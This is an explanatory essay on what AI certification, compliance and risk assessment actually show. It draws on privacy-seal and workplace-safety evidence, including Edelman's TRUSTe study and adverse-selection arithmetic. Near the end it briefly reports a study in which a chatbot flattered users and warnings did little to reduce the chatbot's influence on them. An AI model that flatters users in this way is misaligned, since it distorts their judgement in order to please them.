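# Certification, compliance and risk assessment as grounds for trusting AI systems

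## What certification, compliance and risk assessment each claim

Assurance is evidence an organisation gives others that it, or a system it makes or uses, is as good as it claims. The practice began in accounting, where outside accountants check a company's financial statements for fraud and error, and later spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management. Assurance for artificial intelligence (AI) takes three main forms. In certification, an outside body gives the organisation a certificate. In compliance, the organisation shows that it meets legal requirements. In risk assessment, the organisation judges what harm a system could do and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and repeats the assessment while the system is in use.

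Certification, compliance and risk assessment each support a different claim, though people often speak of them as interchangeable. A buyer who mistakes one for another may rely on something that nobody checked.

### Three statements about a hiring tool

Some tools read job applications and rank the applicants. *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), a post by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), gives a similar example, in which an employer buys recruitment software off the shelf. Both the employer and the applicants need grounds for believing that the software is safe, although neither built it.

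ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. What a certificate establishes depends almost entirely on what was examined and which standard was used. Workday, a large vendor of personnel and hiring software, engaged the audit firm Schellman to certify its AI governance programme to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. This is a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes and sets no required level of performance for its products. In its announcement, Workday mentions fairness testing among the practices that its outside evaluations validated. An auditor can confirm that a company tests its products for fairness without confirming that any product did well.

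A vendor that relies on compliance claims to have done what the law requires. That can be true whether or not an outsider has checked, and the EU's AI Act, for example, leaves makers of hiring tools to assess their own compliance. The value of the claim depends on what the law requires. If the only duty is to tell applicants that software will rank them, a vendor can comply fully with a tool that ranks them at random.

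A risk assessment supports a less definite claim: "We considered what harm this tool could do, how likely and how severe it would be, and we judge the safeguards good enough." There is no fixed list of questions. An assessor might ask whether the tool marks down people with career gaps, whether recruiters still read the lowest-ranked applications, or what changes when the vendor updates the model. The assessor also has to decide whose harm counts. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) used "risk assessment" for threats to the business itself, such as damage to its reputation, and "impact assessment" for effects on matters such as equality and human rights. The wider sense of "risk assessment" covers both, but a buyer who receives a document with that heading should check whose risks it covers.

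### The certification chain

Several organisations stand behind an accredited certificate, each with its own job. For the management of AI the chain currently runs as follows.

1. ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish the standard, ISO/IEC 42001. ISO itself certifies nobody and does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification, so no company is ever "certified by ISO".
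2. A certification body, such as Schellman or the British firm BSI, audits a company against the standard and issues the certificate.
3. An accreditation body examines the certification body and formally recognises it as competent and impartial. In the UK this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).
4. An international association of accreditation bodies sits at the top. According to BIPM's *Global ACI*, a page from the international weights and measures bureau, the Global Accreditation Cooperation took over this role from two older associations on 1 January 2026.

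*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, describes what the certification body does in the second step. Its auditors compare the company's written policies and procedures with the standard, within a stated scope. They also audit, on a continuing basis, whether the company follows those policies. The body then publishes a list of the organisations it has certified and the scope of each certificate. The scope matters to a buyer because a certificate may cover one part of a business but not the part that makes the hiring tool.

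Certification bodies must meet standards too. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to auditors of any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for auditors of AI management systems. ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 only in July 2025. UKAS granted its first accreditation for this work to BSI, which BSI (2025) announced that November; BSI also held an accreditation from the Dutch authority. Certifiers were selling certificates before all of this was in place. Workday (2025) announced its own in June, in a press release that described its results as "third party accreditations", which is the wrong term by ISO's definitions because accreditation is what a certifier receives.

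ISO points out that accreditation is not compulsory for certifiers and that one without it may still be reputable, so the word "certified" on a vendor's website does not show whether anyone has assessed the certifier. The chain of oversight ends with the accreditation bodies. Carnahan and Phelps note that these bodies declare their own conformity with the standard that applies to them and are assessed by staff from similar bodies.

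Accreditation gives a buyer more confidence that the auditors were competent and impartial, but it doesn't widen what they examined. UKAS examines BSI, and BSI examines how a client manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require any outsider to measure how well the client's hiring tool ranks people.

### First, second and third parties

Specialists also classify checks by who performs them. In the ISO definitions that Carnahan and Phelps reproduce, a first-party check is done by the organisation that provides the product, a second-party check by someone with a user's interest in it, and a third-party check by someone independent of both. A vendor that tests its own hiring tool is doing a first-party check. An employer that tries the tool on last year's applications before buying it is doing a second-party check, and an outside laboratory with no stake in the sale would be doing a third-party check.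 A supplier's own statement that it meets a standard is called a declaration, and only a third party's statement counts as certification.

Carnahan and Phelps say that declarations generally suit products whose faults would do little damage, or markets where penalties are adequate and the authorities can get a faulty product withdrawn. The vendor knows its product best but has the most to lose from bad news. CDEI concluded that in many cases the business interests of suppliers and buyers make first- and second-party checks insufficient.

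Employers can only partly check the tool, because they see how the people they hired turn out but rarely learn anything about the good candidates it ranked at the bottom. Those candidates have no role in the arrangement as supplier, customer or examiner.

### Compliance assurance and risk assurance

CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) sorted assurance methods into two families. Compliance assurance compares a system with existing standards. It includes certification, accreditation, business audits and formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a requirement. Risk assurance is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it may do. It includes impact assessments, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and bias audits, which test whether a tool treats groups of people differently.

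When criteria are fixed, two competent checkers should reach the same answer, and buyers can compare products. But the check gives no assurance about anything the criteria omit. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but omits the heating element cannot provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. An open-ended assessment can cover the heating element, but only if someone thinks of it, and readers may find it hard to tell from the finished document whether the assessor was careful or lenient.

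CDEI also considered independent third parties essential for compliance assurance but not for risk assurance, because the responsible executive has to make the final judgement and outsiders only contribute expertise. That is reasonable when the assessment is meant to help the executive decide. But once the company offers the same assessment to customers as a reason to trust its product, the executive has an interest in a favourable answer, and CDEI's own argument against relying on first-party checks applies.

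The two families are easy to confuse, partly because the word "audit" covers both. It can mean checking records against a rule, or sending in two equally good résumés, one with a white British-sounding name and the other with a South Asian-sounding one, to see which does better. CDEI found that people mistakenly used impact assessments as compliance checks, which made them long and burdensome, and expected audits to achieve goals that only an open-ended inquiry could reach. A method can also move from one family to the other. Once a law prescribes the exact calculation for a bias audit, the auditor can carry it out without judging whether it is the right one.

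CDEI wanted compliance methods and impact assessments to be used together. It suggested that compliance methods deal with basic safety and quality problems that recur everywhere, while impact assessments draw on the deploying organisation's knowledge of its own circumstances. For example, a developer would look for bias internally and then have an outside party check that work.

The plan requires standards precise enough to check against, and in 2021 CDEI considered their absence the main barrier. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a water pipe, for which a performance standard states the pressure the pipe must withstand and the test that will show it. A standard for a hiring tool might set a maximum gap between the rates at which the tool selects men and women, and prescribe how to measure that gap. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023),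 which drew on conversations with experts in fields from aerospace to medical devices, reported that certification was consistently among the last tools to mature, because standards and test methods have to come first.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the department considered certifying individual assurance professionals, certifying their processes and accrediting their firms, and decided to start with the professionals.

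### Trust, trustworthiness and the market for lemons

A certificate can succeed commercially without being informative. CDEI distinguished trust, which is whether people rely on a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves it. People are exposed to harm if they trust an untrustworthy system, and they miss out on the benefits of a trustworthy one if they distrust it. The aim is justified trust, where people's trust matches the system's trustworthiness. CDEI saw two obstacles to this. Someone must find out whether the system is trustworthy, and must then communicate the finding to people who cannot repeat the assessment.

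The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to talk of "rebuilding trust". In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life" and gave the example of the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. She argues that people should decide whether to trust someone by asking if that party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Her Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* adds that attitudes of trust are not tied to evidence, so polls about them give no useful evidence of who is trustworthy. If customers feel more confident in a vendor after it obtains a certificate, their confidence does not show that the vendor is trustworthy.

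Buyers look for signals of quality because they cannot see it for themselves. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the classic analysis, uses the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). The owner knows how good the car is and the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale.

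The economist George Akerlof showed that the process can destroy a market. In his example, the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer would value it at 1.5x, so every car has a price that would suit both. But buyers know only the market price, p, and not the quality of each car. Owners will sell only cars they value at less than p, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. At any price, the cars on offer are worth less than that price to buyers on average, so no cars are sold.

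Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, licences and certificates of skill such as university degrees. He added that the certifying institution must be credible. Employers who doubt a school's standards will ignore its diplomas, which hurts its able pupils.

Buyers of hiring tools, like buyers of used cars, struggle to judge quality, and probably struggle more. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, distinguish two kinds of quality that are hard for buyers to observe. Credence attributes can be observed only over many observations or at great cost. Bias is one example, because a rejected applicant cannot tell from a single decision whether the tool is biased. Outsiders cannot observe Potemkin attributes, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system before release, however long they watch. A certifier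 with access to the relevant records can report on both. Whether buyers should believe such reports depends on how often they are wrong and who requests them.

### How far a certificate should move belief

In an invented example, 100 of the 1,000 hiring tools on the market are unsafe. Every vendor applies for a certificate, and 95% of the safe tools pass. If the test is lax and 60% of the unsafe tools also pass, the certifier approves 855 safe tools and 60 unsafe ones, so 6.6% of certified tools are unsafe. If the test is strict and only 10% of the unsafe tools pass, 1.2% of certified tools are unsafe. A buyer choosing at random from all 1,000 tools would have a 10% chance of getting an unsafe one, so both certificates reduce the risk, but the lax one does not reduce it by much.

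If the scheme is voluntary, vendors of unsafe tools might be keener to join because they have more need to reassure customers, while many vendors of safe tools rely on their reputations and save the fee. We can assume that 60% of unsafe tools apply and only 20% of safe ones. Economists call this adverse selection. Akerlof described it in medical insurance, where each rise in premiums leaves customers who are more certain that they will fall ill. Something similar happened with privacy seals on websites.

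| Who applies | Test | Safe tools certified | Unsafe tools certified | Unsafe share of certified tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 tools | Lax | 855 | 60 | 6.6% |
| All 1,000 tools | Strict | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 180 safe, 60 unsafe | Lax | 171 | 36 | 17% |
| 180 safe, 60 unsafe | Strict | 171 | 6 | 3.4% |

Of the tools with the lax certificate, 17% are now unsafe, compared with 10% of the whole market and about 8% of the tools without a certificate. A buyer who insisted on the certificate would be about twice as likely to get an unsafe tool as a buyer who chose one without it, even though the test rejects unsafe tools far more often than safe ones.

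Before anyone applies, the odds that a tool is unsafe are 1 to 9. Unsafe tools are three times as likely as safe ones to apply, and 0.63 times as likely to pass the lax test (60% against 95%). Together, these factors multiply the odds by 1.9, so a certified tool is more likely to be unsafe than the average tool. With applicants this skewed, a certificate is evidence of safety only if fewer than about 32% of unsafe applicants pass, which brings the combined factor below 1.

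The calculation treats each tool's safety as fixed before the vendor applies, so it leaves out one possible benefit of certification. Cihon and colleagues stress that a certificate can give companies a reason to improve. If half of the unsafe applicants repaired their tools before the test, the lax certificate's figure would fall from 17% to about 8%. That would still be slightly worse than the market average, which the same repairs would lower to 7%.

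Mandatory certification would remove the skew from self-selection, because everyone would have to apply. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, considered requiring certification before release, which amounts to licensing. It judged that licensing all AI systems would be impractical because so many products will contain them, and recorded a concern that licensing would protect established companies from new competitors. Most AI certification is therefore likely to remain voluntary and subject to self-selection.

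### Five questions for any case

Buyers rarely have figures like these. A public list of certificate holders shows who passed, but not how many unsafe applicants the certifier turned away. Buyers can ask five simpler questions to help make up for the missing figures, and these apply equally to a certificate, a finding of compliance and a risk assessment.

An account of who checks an AI system should cover the assessors' competence as well as their independence. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* argues that even a rigorous evaluation may not be enough if nobody has confidence in the people who performed it. The evidence available to assessors also matters, and Cihon and colleagues recommend assessors who gather their own instead of reading only what the applicant supplies.

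Certification, compliance checks and risk assessments may cover the tool, the company's procedures or a file of documents. A buyer who wants to know about one of these learns little from an examination of another. A checker can also apply the criteria perfectly and still miss a hazard that they don't cover, as with the coffee pot's cord.

A certificate describes an AI system as it was when last examined. Vendors update models and employers put them to new uses, so the system needs to be checked again for the certificate to stay accurate. This repeated checking is called surveillance, and some certification programmes treat it as optional.

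ISO advises companies to evaluate several certification bodies before choosing one, so a company selects its own examiner, and it normally pays the fee too. A certification body known for failing companies may attract fewer clients. CDEI warned of the same incentive among companies that buy assurance, which can commission the checks that make them look good and skip the others.

Cihon and colleagues found in the research on certification that applicants change what they do, rather than how they describe it, only if failure would damage their reputation or lose them business. A bad result may lead to a lost certificate, a fine or a product being withdrawn from sale, or to nothing that an outsider would notice. Someone who doubts a company's claim to hold an ISO certificate must complain first to the body that issued it, and ISO offers only to help the parties talk.

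## Privacy seals on websites and what they signalled

Internet users in the early 2000s could not see what a website would do with their email address or what its free software would install. Many sites responded by displaying a small badge from TRUSTe, which certified how websites handled personal data. Buyers of AI tools face much the same problem as those users. In the case of the web seals, an outsider was able to compare certified and uncertified sites using a measure of safety that did not come from the certifier.

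### How TRUSTe certified websites

TRUSTe's founders included established companies that preferred private certification to privacy rules from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and in 1999 the FTC endorsed the approach. According to *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, by the economist Benjamin Edelman (2009), sites paid up to $7,999 a year, and TRUSTe relied mainly on their self-assessments. Sites had to disclose what information they collected and how they used it, and to take part in a complaints process called Watchdog.

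Some of the other rules repeated what sites already had to do. US spam law required a way to unsubscribe, for example, and the credit card networks required encryption of card numbers. No rule limited how many emails a site could send or what its downloads could contain.

TRUSTe had few staff and depended on users to report violations. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and, by Edelman's count of its published reports, concluded that none required a change in a member's practices, an on-site audit or a revocation. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site. Its terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

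### Edelman's comparison

Edelman took a list of the web's most popular sites, about 529,000, from a large US internet provider and checked which held a seal. He took evidence of their safety from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a single-use email address into each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It installed downloadable programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware, and it looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

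By this measure, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Most certified sites passed, but they were more than twice as likely as the others to fail. Edelman made the same comparison for BBBOnline, a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a US network of local business associations, and found that sites with that seal were less likely than others to be untrustworthy.

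| | TRUSTe | BBBOnline |
|---|---|---|
| Certified sites in the sample | 924 | 287 |
| Untrustworthy certified sites | 50 (5.4%) | 3 (1.0%) |
| Untrustworthy share of all other sites | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Seals per 100,000 untrustworthy sites | 379 | 23 |
| Seals per 100,000 trustworthy sites | 169 | 55 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 2.2 | 0.4 |

A site's popularity or commercial character might explain TRUSTe's result, so Edelman controlled for traffic and for whether the address ended in .com or .org. He used probit regressions, which estimate how each characteristic shifts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The coefficient on TRUSTe certification went from −0.356 without controls to −0.276 with both, and remained highly significant. He also considered whether sites with sign-up forms and downloads have more ways to fail an automated test. Among those sites alone, the coefficient was −0.187,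 which is still statistically significant, but the smaller figure suggests that the sites' complexity accounts for part of the gap.

The evidence for BBBOnline is weaker. If its members had been average, about seven of the 287 would have been untrustworthy, and chance would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. BBBOnline's coefficient was not statistically significant in any regression. For complex sites, the published table gives a negative coefficient, although Edelman writes that the advantage held. It is safer to conclude that BBBOnline showed no clear sign of TRUSTe's problem than that its seal identified unusually good sites.

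### Why the two seals gave opposite signals

Both organisations charged the sites they certified, and BBBOnline's top fee of $7,000 a year was close to TRUSTe's, so who paid cannot by itself explain the difference. The last row of the table is the equivalent of the 1.9 in the hiring-tool example, which combined how likely unsafe tools were to apply and to pass, relative to safe ones. A value above 1 means that the seal is evidence against trusting a site.

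BBBOnline's requirements probably made untrustworthy sites both less likely to apply and less likely to pass. An applicant had to belong to a local BBB chapter, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow about three dozen privacy rules. A site that expected to fail had little reason to pay and wait, and one that applied anyway faced an examiner who might know the business. If untrustworthy sites had been three times as likely to apply, as in the hiring example, BBBOnline would have had to pass them at about a seventh of the rate for trustworthy sites to reach its ratio of 0.4. TRUSTe asked sites to describe themselves, which gave it little chance of separating the two groups.

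BBBOnline's privacy programme stayed small because it was strict. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants and later closed to new applicants. The BBB examined the roughly 50,000 members of its separate "reliability" seal programme less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the members of the privacy programme.

In theory a seal as uninformative as TRUSTe's should disappear, because users would learn to ignore it and sites would stop paying. Edelman suggested that some users learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and later applicants could benefit from the reputation those companies had given the seal. He checked this with archived membership lists. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 sites in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The last figure is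 lower than the main sample's 5.4%, probably because the full list included sites too obscure for that sample. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he had to assume that their trustworthiness had not changed.

### TRUSTe's reply

Edelman published a first version of the study in 2006. In a blog post that September, TRUSTe (2006) called its own processes rigorous. It said that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website before receiving the seal.

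TRUSTe's rejection rate does not show that its seal was a reliable sign of trustworthiness. If that rate applied to the sites in Edelman's sample, about 1,050 had applied and TRUSTe had rejected 126. Even if all 126 were untrustworthy, which is the assumption most favourable to TRUSTe, it still certified 28% of the untrustworthy applicants. About one applicant in six would then have been untrustworthy, compared with one in forty sites overall. Given Edelman's result, better screening would imply that a larger share of applicants were untrustworthy. If TRUSTe instead rejected trustworthy and untrustworthy sites at the same rate, its review did nothing to separate them.

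The claim about required changes concerns a treatment effect, in which certification improves the sites that go through it. Edelman's explanation was a selection effect, in which the seal attracts worse sites. Carolyn Hodge, replying for TRUSTe in the comments below the post, wrote that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies and TRUSTe's was to make companies change. Some may well have improved, but SiteAdvisor's results describe sites that TRUSTe had already certified, so the 5.4% already reflects any improvement. A site could also satisfy TRUSTe by rewording its privacy policy, which would not reduce the spam it sent.

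TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. An overly strict test would raise the share of sites rated untrustworthy among both certified and uncertified sites. It could create the gap between the two groups only by being stricter with certified sites, which is why the regression on complex sites matters.

The objection that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe examined different things is stronger. TRUSTe certified that a site followed its published privacy policy and gave users notice and choice. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. Edelman's figures therefore show that the seal was a poor guide to spam and spyware, but not how many certified sites broke their own privacy policies. Edelman replied that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct.

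Edelman had also named four dubious sites from TRUSTe's membership list. TRUSTe answered that two had left the programme, a third had never been certified and was listed by mistake, and the fourth would soon have to submit its software for certification. One of the two that had left, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and in testing its sign-up form had produced 485 emails a week. Edelman pointed out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held its certificate for more than 13 months, and that some of the mistaken listings had lasted at least 17 months.

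This evidence covers one lax scheme and the hazards of the web around 2006. Edelman compared sites at a single time and could not see how any of them behaved before certification, so his study cannot measure how certification affected their behaviour. It also does not show that certificates in general attract bad applicants, since BBBOnline operated in the same market with no obvious problem of this kind.

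### The missed yearly rechecks

TRUSTe promised to recheck every certified company each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, and that it had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to pay $200,000.

The press report *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014) gave the company's explanation that the missed rechecks involved clients with multi-year contracts and made up less than 10% of the annual reviews due in that period. TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said that 90% of these clients had two-year contracts and so received a review every other year. Visitors to those sites saw the same seal whether or not TRUSTe had reviewed the site that year.

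In March 2015 the FTC (2015) approved a final order that prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes. TRUSTe's settlement payment came to less than $200 for each missed review. Consumer groups considered it far too low to deter future violations, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The FTC answered that the amount reflected a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missed reviews.

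### How users respond to seals and labels

TRUSTe's clients evidently thought the seal influenced visitors. Hundreds of companies renewed it year after year, and TRUSTe advertised that one site, Realty Tracker, had reported more registrations after adding it. Experiments can test whether people trust a seal without knowing how accurate it is.

Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why so skeptical?*, showed 757 people in the US the website of an invented cloud storage service with an invented security seal. Four of the five groups then read a magazine article that described the seal as either reliable or unreliable and its issuer as either credible or not. Criticism of either the seal or its issuer left readers more sceptical of both than the wholly favourable article did. Readers doubted even a seal described as reliable if the article discredited its issuer. Participants who mistrusted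 the issuer also tended to mistrust the storage company. All five groups saw the seal, so the experiment cannot show whether a seal is better than no seal. It does suggest that people discount a bad seal once they are warned about it, but ordinary visitors to TRUSTe-certified sites got no such warning.

Certification labels for AI have produced mixed results. In one experiment, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of the research, reports that participants' average trust rating before using the system was 3.53 for certified versions and 3.19 for uncertified ones. Once they had used it, their trust depended mainly on the system's reliability, and the certificate had no direct effect. When a system performed badly, people were more disappointed if it was certified, because they had expected more of it.

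The effect was larger in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), which asked people to imagine applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI hiring tool. Among 128 participants, a "trustworthy AI" label raised trust by nearly one point on a seven-point scale and willingness to use the tool by 1.1 points. In a second study with 232 participants, a simple label raised willingness by 2.2 points, and one that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5. Because the tool did not exist, these gains could not have come from how well it ranked applicants. A third study found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less. This would put vendors at a disadvantage if their tools were safe but they chose not to pay for a certificate.

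Other researchers found little or no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people how much of an imaginary inheritance they would hand to an automated investment adviser. Trust was about the same whether the adviser had no assurance, a certificate from a reliable agency or a mathematical proof that it respected the client's preferences, but it changed substantially once participants learned whether the investment had succeeded. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that AI seals generally did not affect trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. However, Scharowski (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and concluded that labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively.

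A measurement may help people more than a badge. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, built a simulated market in which participants could delegate decisions to AI systems, some of them poor. When participants could see each system's accuracy score, which covered only part of its quality, they avoided the poor systems at high rates, and the benefit was enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. When participants were shown everything about a system's quality, they still underused good systems, delegating only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

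People's opinions of a system can also change without much change in their behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and how likely they said they were to return to it, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. The study tested warnings rather than certificates, but its result is a reason for caution about the MyJob studies, which measured what people said they would do.

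## Management-system certificates, from workplace safety to AI

TRUSTe's seal was more common among untrustworthy websites than among trustworthy ones. American researchers found that certificates for OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard, were instead more common among safer workplaces, even though employers chose and paid their own certifiers and the standard set no limit on injuries. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, OHSAS 18001 was a management-system standard. It required employers to look for hazards, make someone responsible for each, train staff, investigate accidents and correct what went wrong. ISO 45001 has since replaced it, but the older standard was in use long enough for researchers to compare certificates with injury records.

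### Injuries at certified workplaces in the US

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) matched certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data that workplaces had reported to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Martin Cottam, chair of ISO's committee on workplace health and safety, discussed an earlier version of the study in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from the certification company LRQA. Ten large certification bodies had given the researchers the name, address and certification date of just over 1,300 American workplaces. The Bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year and private employers must answer, so its data cover workplaces with and without a certificate. According to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, the research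 focused on roughly 300 certified workplaces. That number is probably so much smaller than 1,300 because a random survey seldom reaches the same site both before and after certification.

The researchers first looked for a selection effect. With each additional case of injury or illness, a workplace's odds of adopting the standard in the next two years fell by 21%, so a site with three more cases than an otherwise similar one had about half the odds. With each case serious enough to involve lost time, the odds fell by 36%.

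To estimate the effect of certification, the researchers used propensity score matching to pair certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to seek a certificate, judging by their recorded characteristics. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the certified sites with the change at their matches over the same years. Suppose that yearly cases fell from 10 to 9 at the uncertified sites and from 10 to 7.2 at the certified ones. Without certification, the certified sites would probably have had 9 cases too, so 7.2 is a reduction of 20%.

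Their estimate was also 20% for all injuries and illnesses, and 24% for cases that forced the worker to change jobs or do restricted work. In the earlier version, cases involving time away from work were 19% lower than in the comparison group. Cottam called the evidence on the most severe injuries rather imprecise.

The injury figures came from a government survey, so the certifiers had no influence over them. But matching cannot remove every difference between the two groups. An employer who resolves to take safety seriously might hire a safety manager and apply for a certificate in the same year, and any drop in injuries due to the manager would then look like an effect of the certificate. The certification company Bureau Veritas claimed in *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) that the research "eliminates all doubt", which is too strong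 for one study of about 300 certified sites in one country.

For a customer choosing between two suppliers, a safety certificate is a good sign whether certification made the workplace safer or the workplace was already safe. A government considering compulsory certification can count only on the improvement that certification itself causes. That improvement might be smaller under compulsory certification, because the estimate comes from employers who volunteered.

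Cottam finds the selection effect intriguing because the standard doesn't require a good safety record. The most likely explanation is that an employer that already manages safety well has less to change before auditors visit the site and compare what people do with what the procedures prescribe. By contrast, TRUSTe's applicants mostly described themselves, which a bad website could do as easily as a good one.

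### Results from other countries

Canadian provinces have a similar scheme, the Certificate of Recognition. Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 uncertified ones and followed them from 2009 to 2020. Certification reduced the rate of lost-time injuries by 28% relative to the change at the uncertified firms. The rate of injuries without lost time did not improve. The researchers found no effect at small firms or at firms outside construction, and they warn that unmeasured selection might explain part of the result in construction.

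The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports an additional reduction of 12% to 14% among certified employers in British Columbia and Alberta. Injury rates also differed between certified firms with low and high audit scores. A buyer might therefore learn more from the score than from the certificate, which is the same for a bare pass and an excellent result.

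Spanish data look much less favorable to certification. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2018) compared 1,898 certified companies with 3,249 uncertified ones. The certified companies reported fewer minor accidents (54 per 1,000 employees, against 62) and fewer serious ones (0.8 against 1.3), but neither difference was statistically significant. Their reported rate of fatal accidents was nearly 13 times as high (0.59 per 1,000 employees, against 0.05), a statistically significant difference.

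The certificate is unlikely to have caused those deaths. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that certification was more common in industries with more accidents, and these averages combine builders with estate agents. The Spanish and American results may both be right, because certified sites can be safer than their direct competitors and still belong to more dangerous trades. If so, the certificate helps a buyer compare the safety of two roofing contractors, but not that of a roofer and an office. However, Cottam mentioned two Spanish studies in which companies that sought certification had worse accident rates than those that did not, so the kind of company that seeks certification may also differ between countries.

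Ghahramani and Summala (2015), in *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury*, followed three certified and three uncertified Iranian manufacturers from 1999 to 2009. At one certified company, average injuries fell from 15.9 to 4.9 per 100 employees a year. Its rate had already dropped from 20.3 in 1999 to 9.4 in 2002, the year of certification, so much of the improvement came before certification could have caused it. Injury rates at the other two certified companies hardly changed, and the researchers found no significant effect overall. With only three certified companies, they would probably have missed a 20% reduction. They also raised the possibility that workplaces deliberately left injuries unregistered, especially after certification, which would make a certificate look more effective than it was.

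Less evidence supports the successor standard, ISO 45001. In *The consequences of ISO 45001*, Joo and Baek (2023) compared matched pairs of Korean workplaces using a 2021 survey. The certified workplaces had an internal environment more favourable to safety, but injuries and deaths did not differ significantly. They suggest that the standard was still new in Korea and point out that certification does not require good results. The comparison covered only one point in time, so they could not see whether any workplace had improved.

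### Procedures without prevention

A management system is supposed to reduce injuries in steps. The audit exposes weak procedures, the employer improves them, better procedures lead to practical measures such as replacing ladders with scaffolding, and fewer people get hurt. Most researchers only compare injuries at certified and uncertified workplaces. Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, studied the steps in between, using a survey of employers' and employees' representatives at 630 certified and 1,917 uncertified Danish workplaces.

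Certified workplaces averaged 72 for procedures and 64 for prevention on scales from 0 to 100, while uncertified ones averaged 63 and 56. Madsen and colleagues then split each scale at the 40th percentile of uncertified workplaces and counted how many workplaces were strong or weak on each.

| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Strong on procedures and prevention | 69.2% | 44.8% |
| Strong on procedures, weak on prevention | 14.8% | 15.3% |
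| Weak on procedures, strong on prevention | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Weak on both | 6.5% | 24.7% |

Most certified workplaces were strong on both procedures and prevention, which counts against the view that employers mainly buy certificates for show. But among certified workplaces with strong procedures, about one in six was weak on prevention. An auditor who read only the paperwork would have approved these workplaces. Those that were weak on both did less safety work than most uncertified workplaces and still held a certificate. Madsen and colleagues think these workplaces probably had trouble meeting the certification requirements. If so, their auditors missed the problem.

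The respondents described their own workplaces at a single point in time, so the survey cannot show whether certification caused the difference. The weak minority of certified workplaces matters more because Danish policy exempted certified workplaces from a visit by the labour inspectorate.

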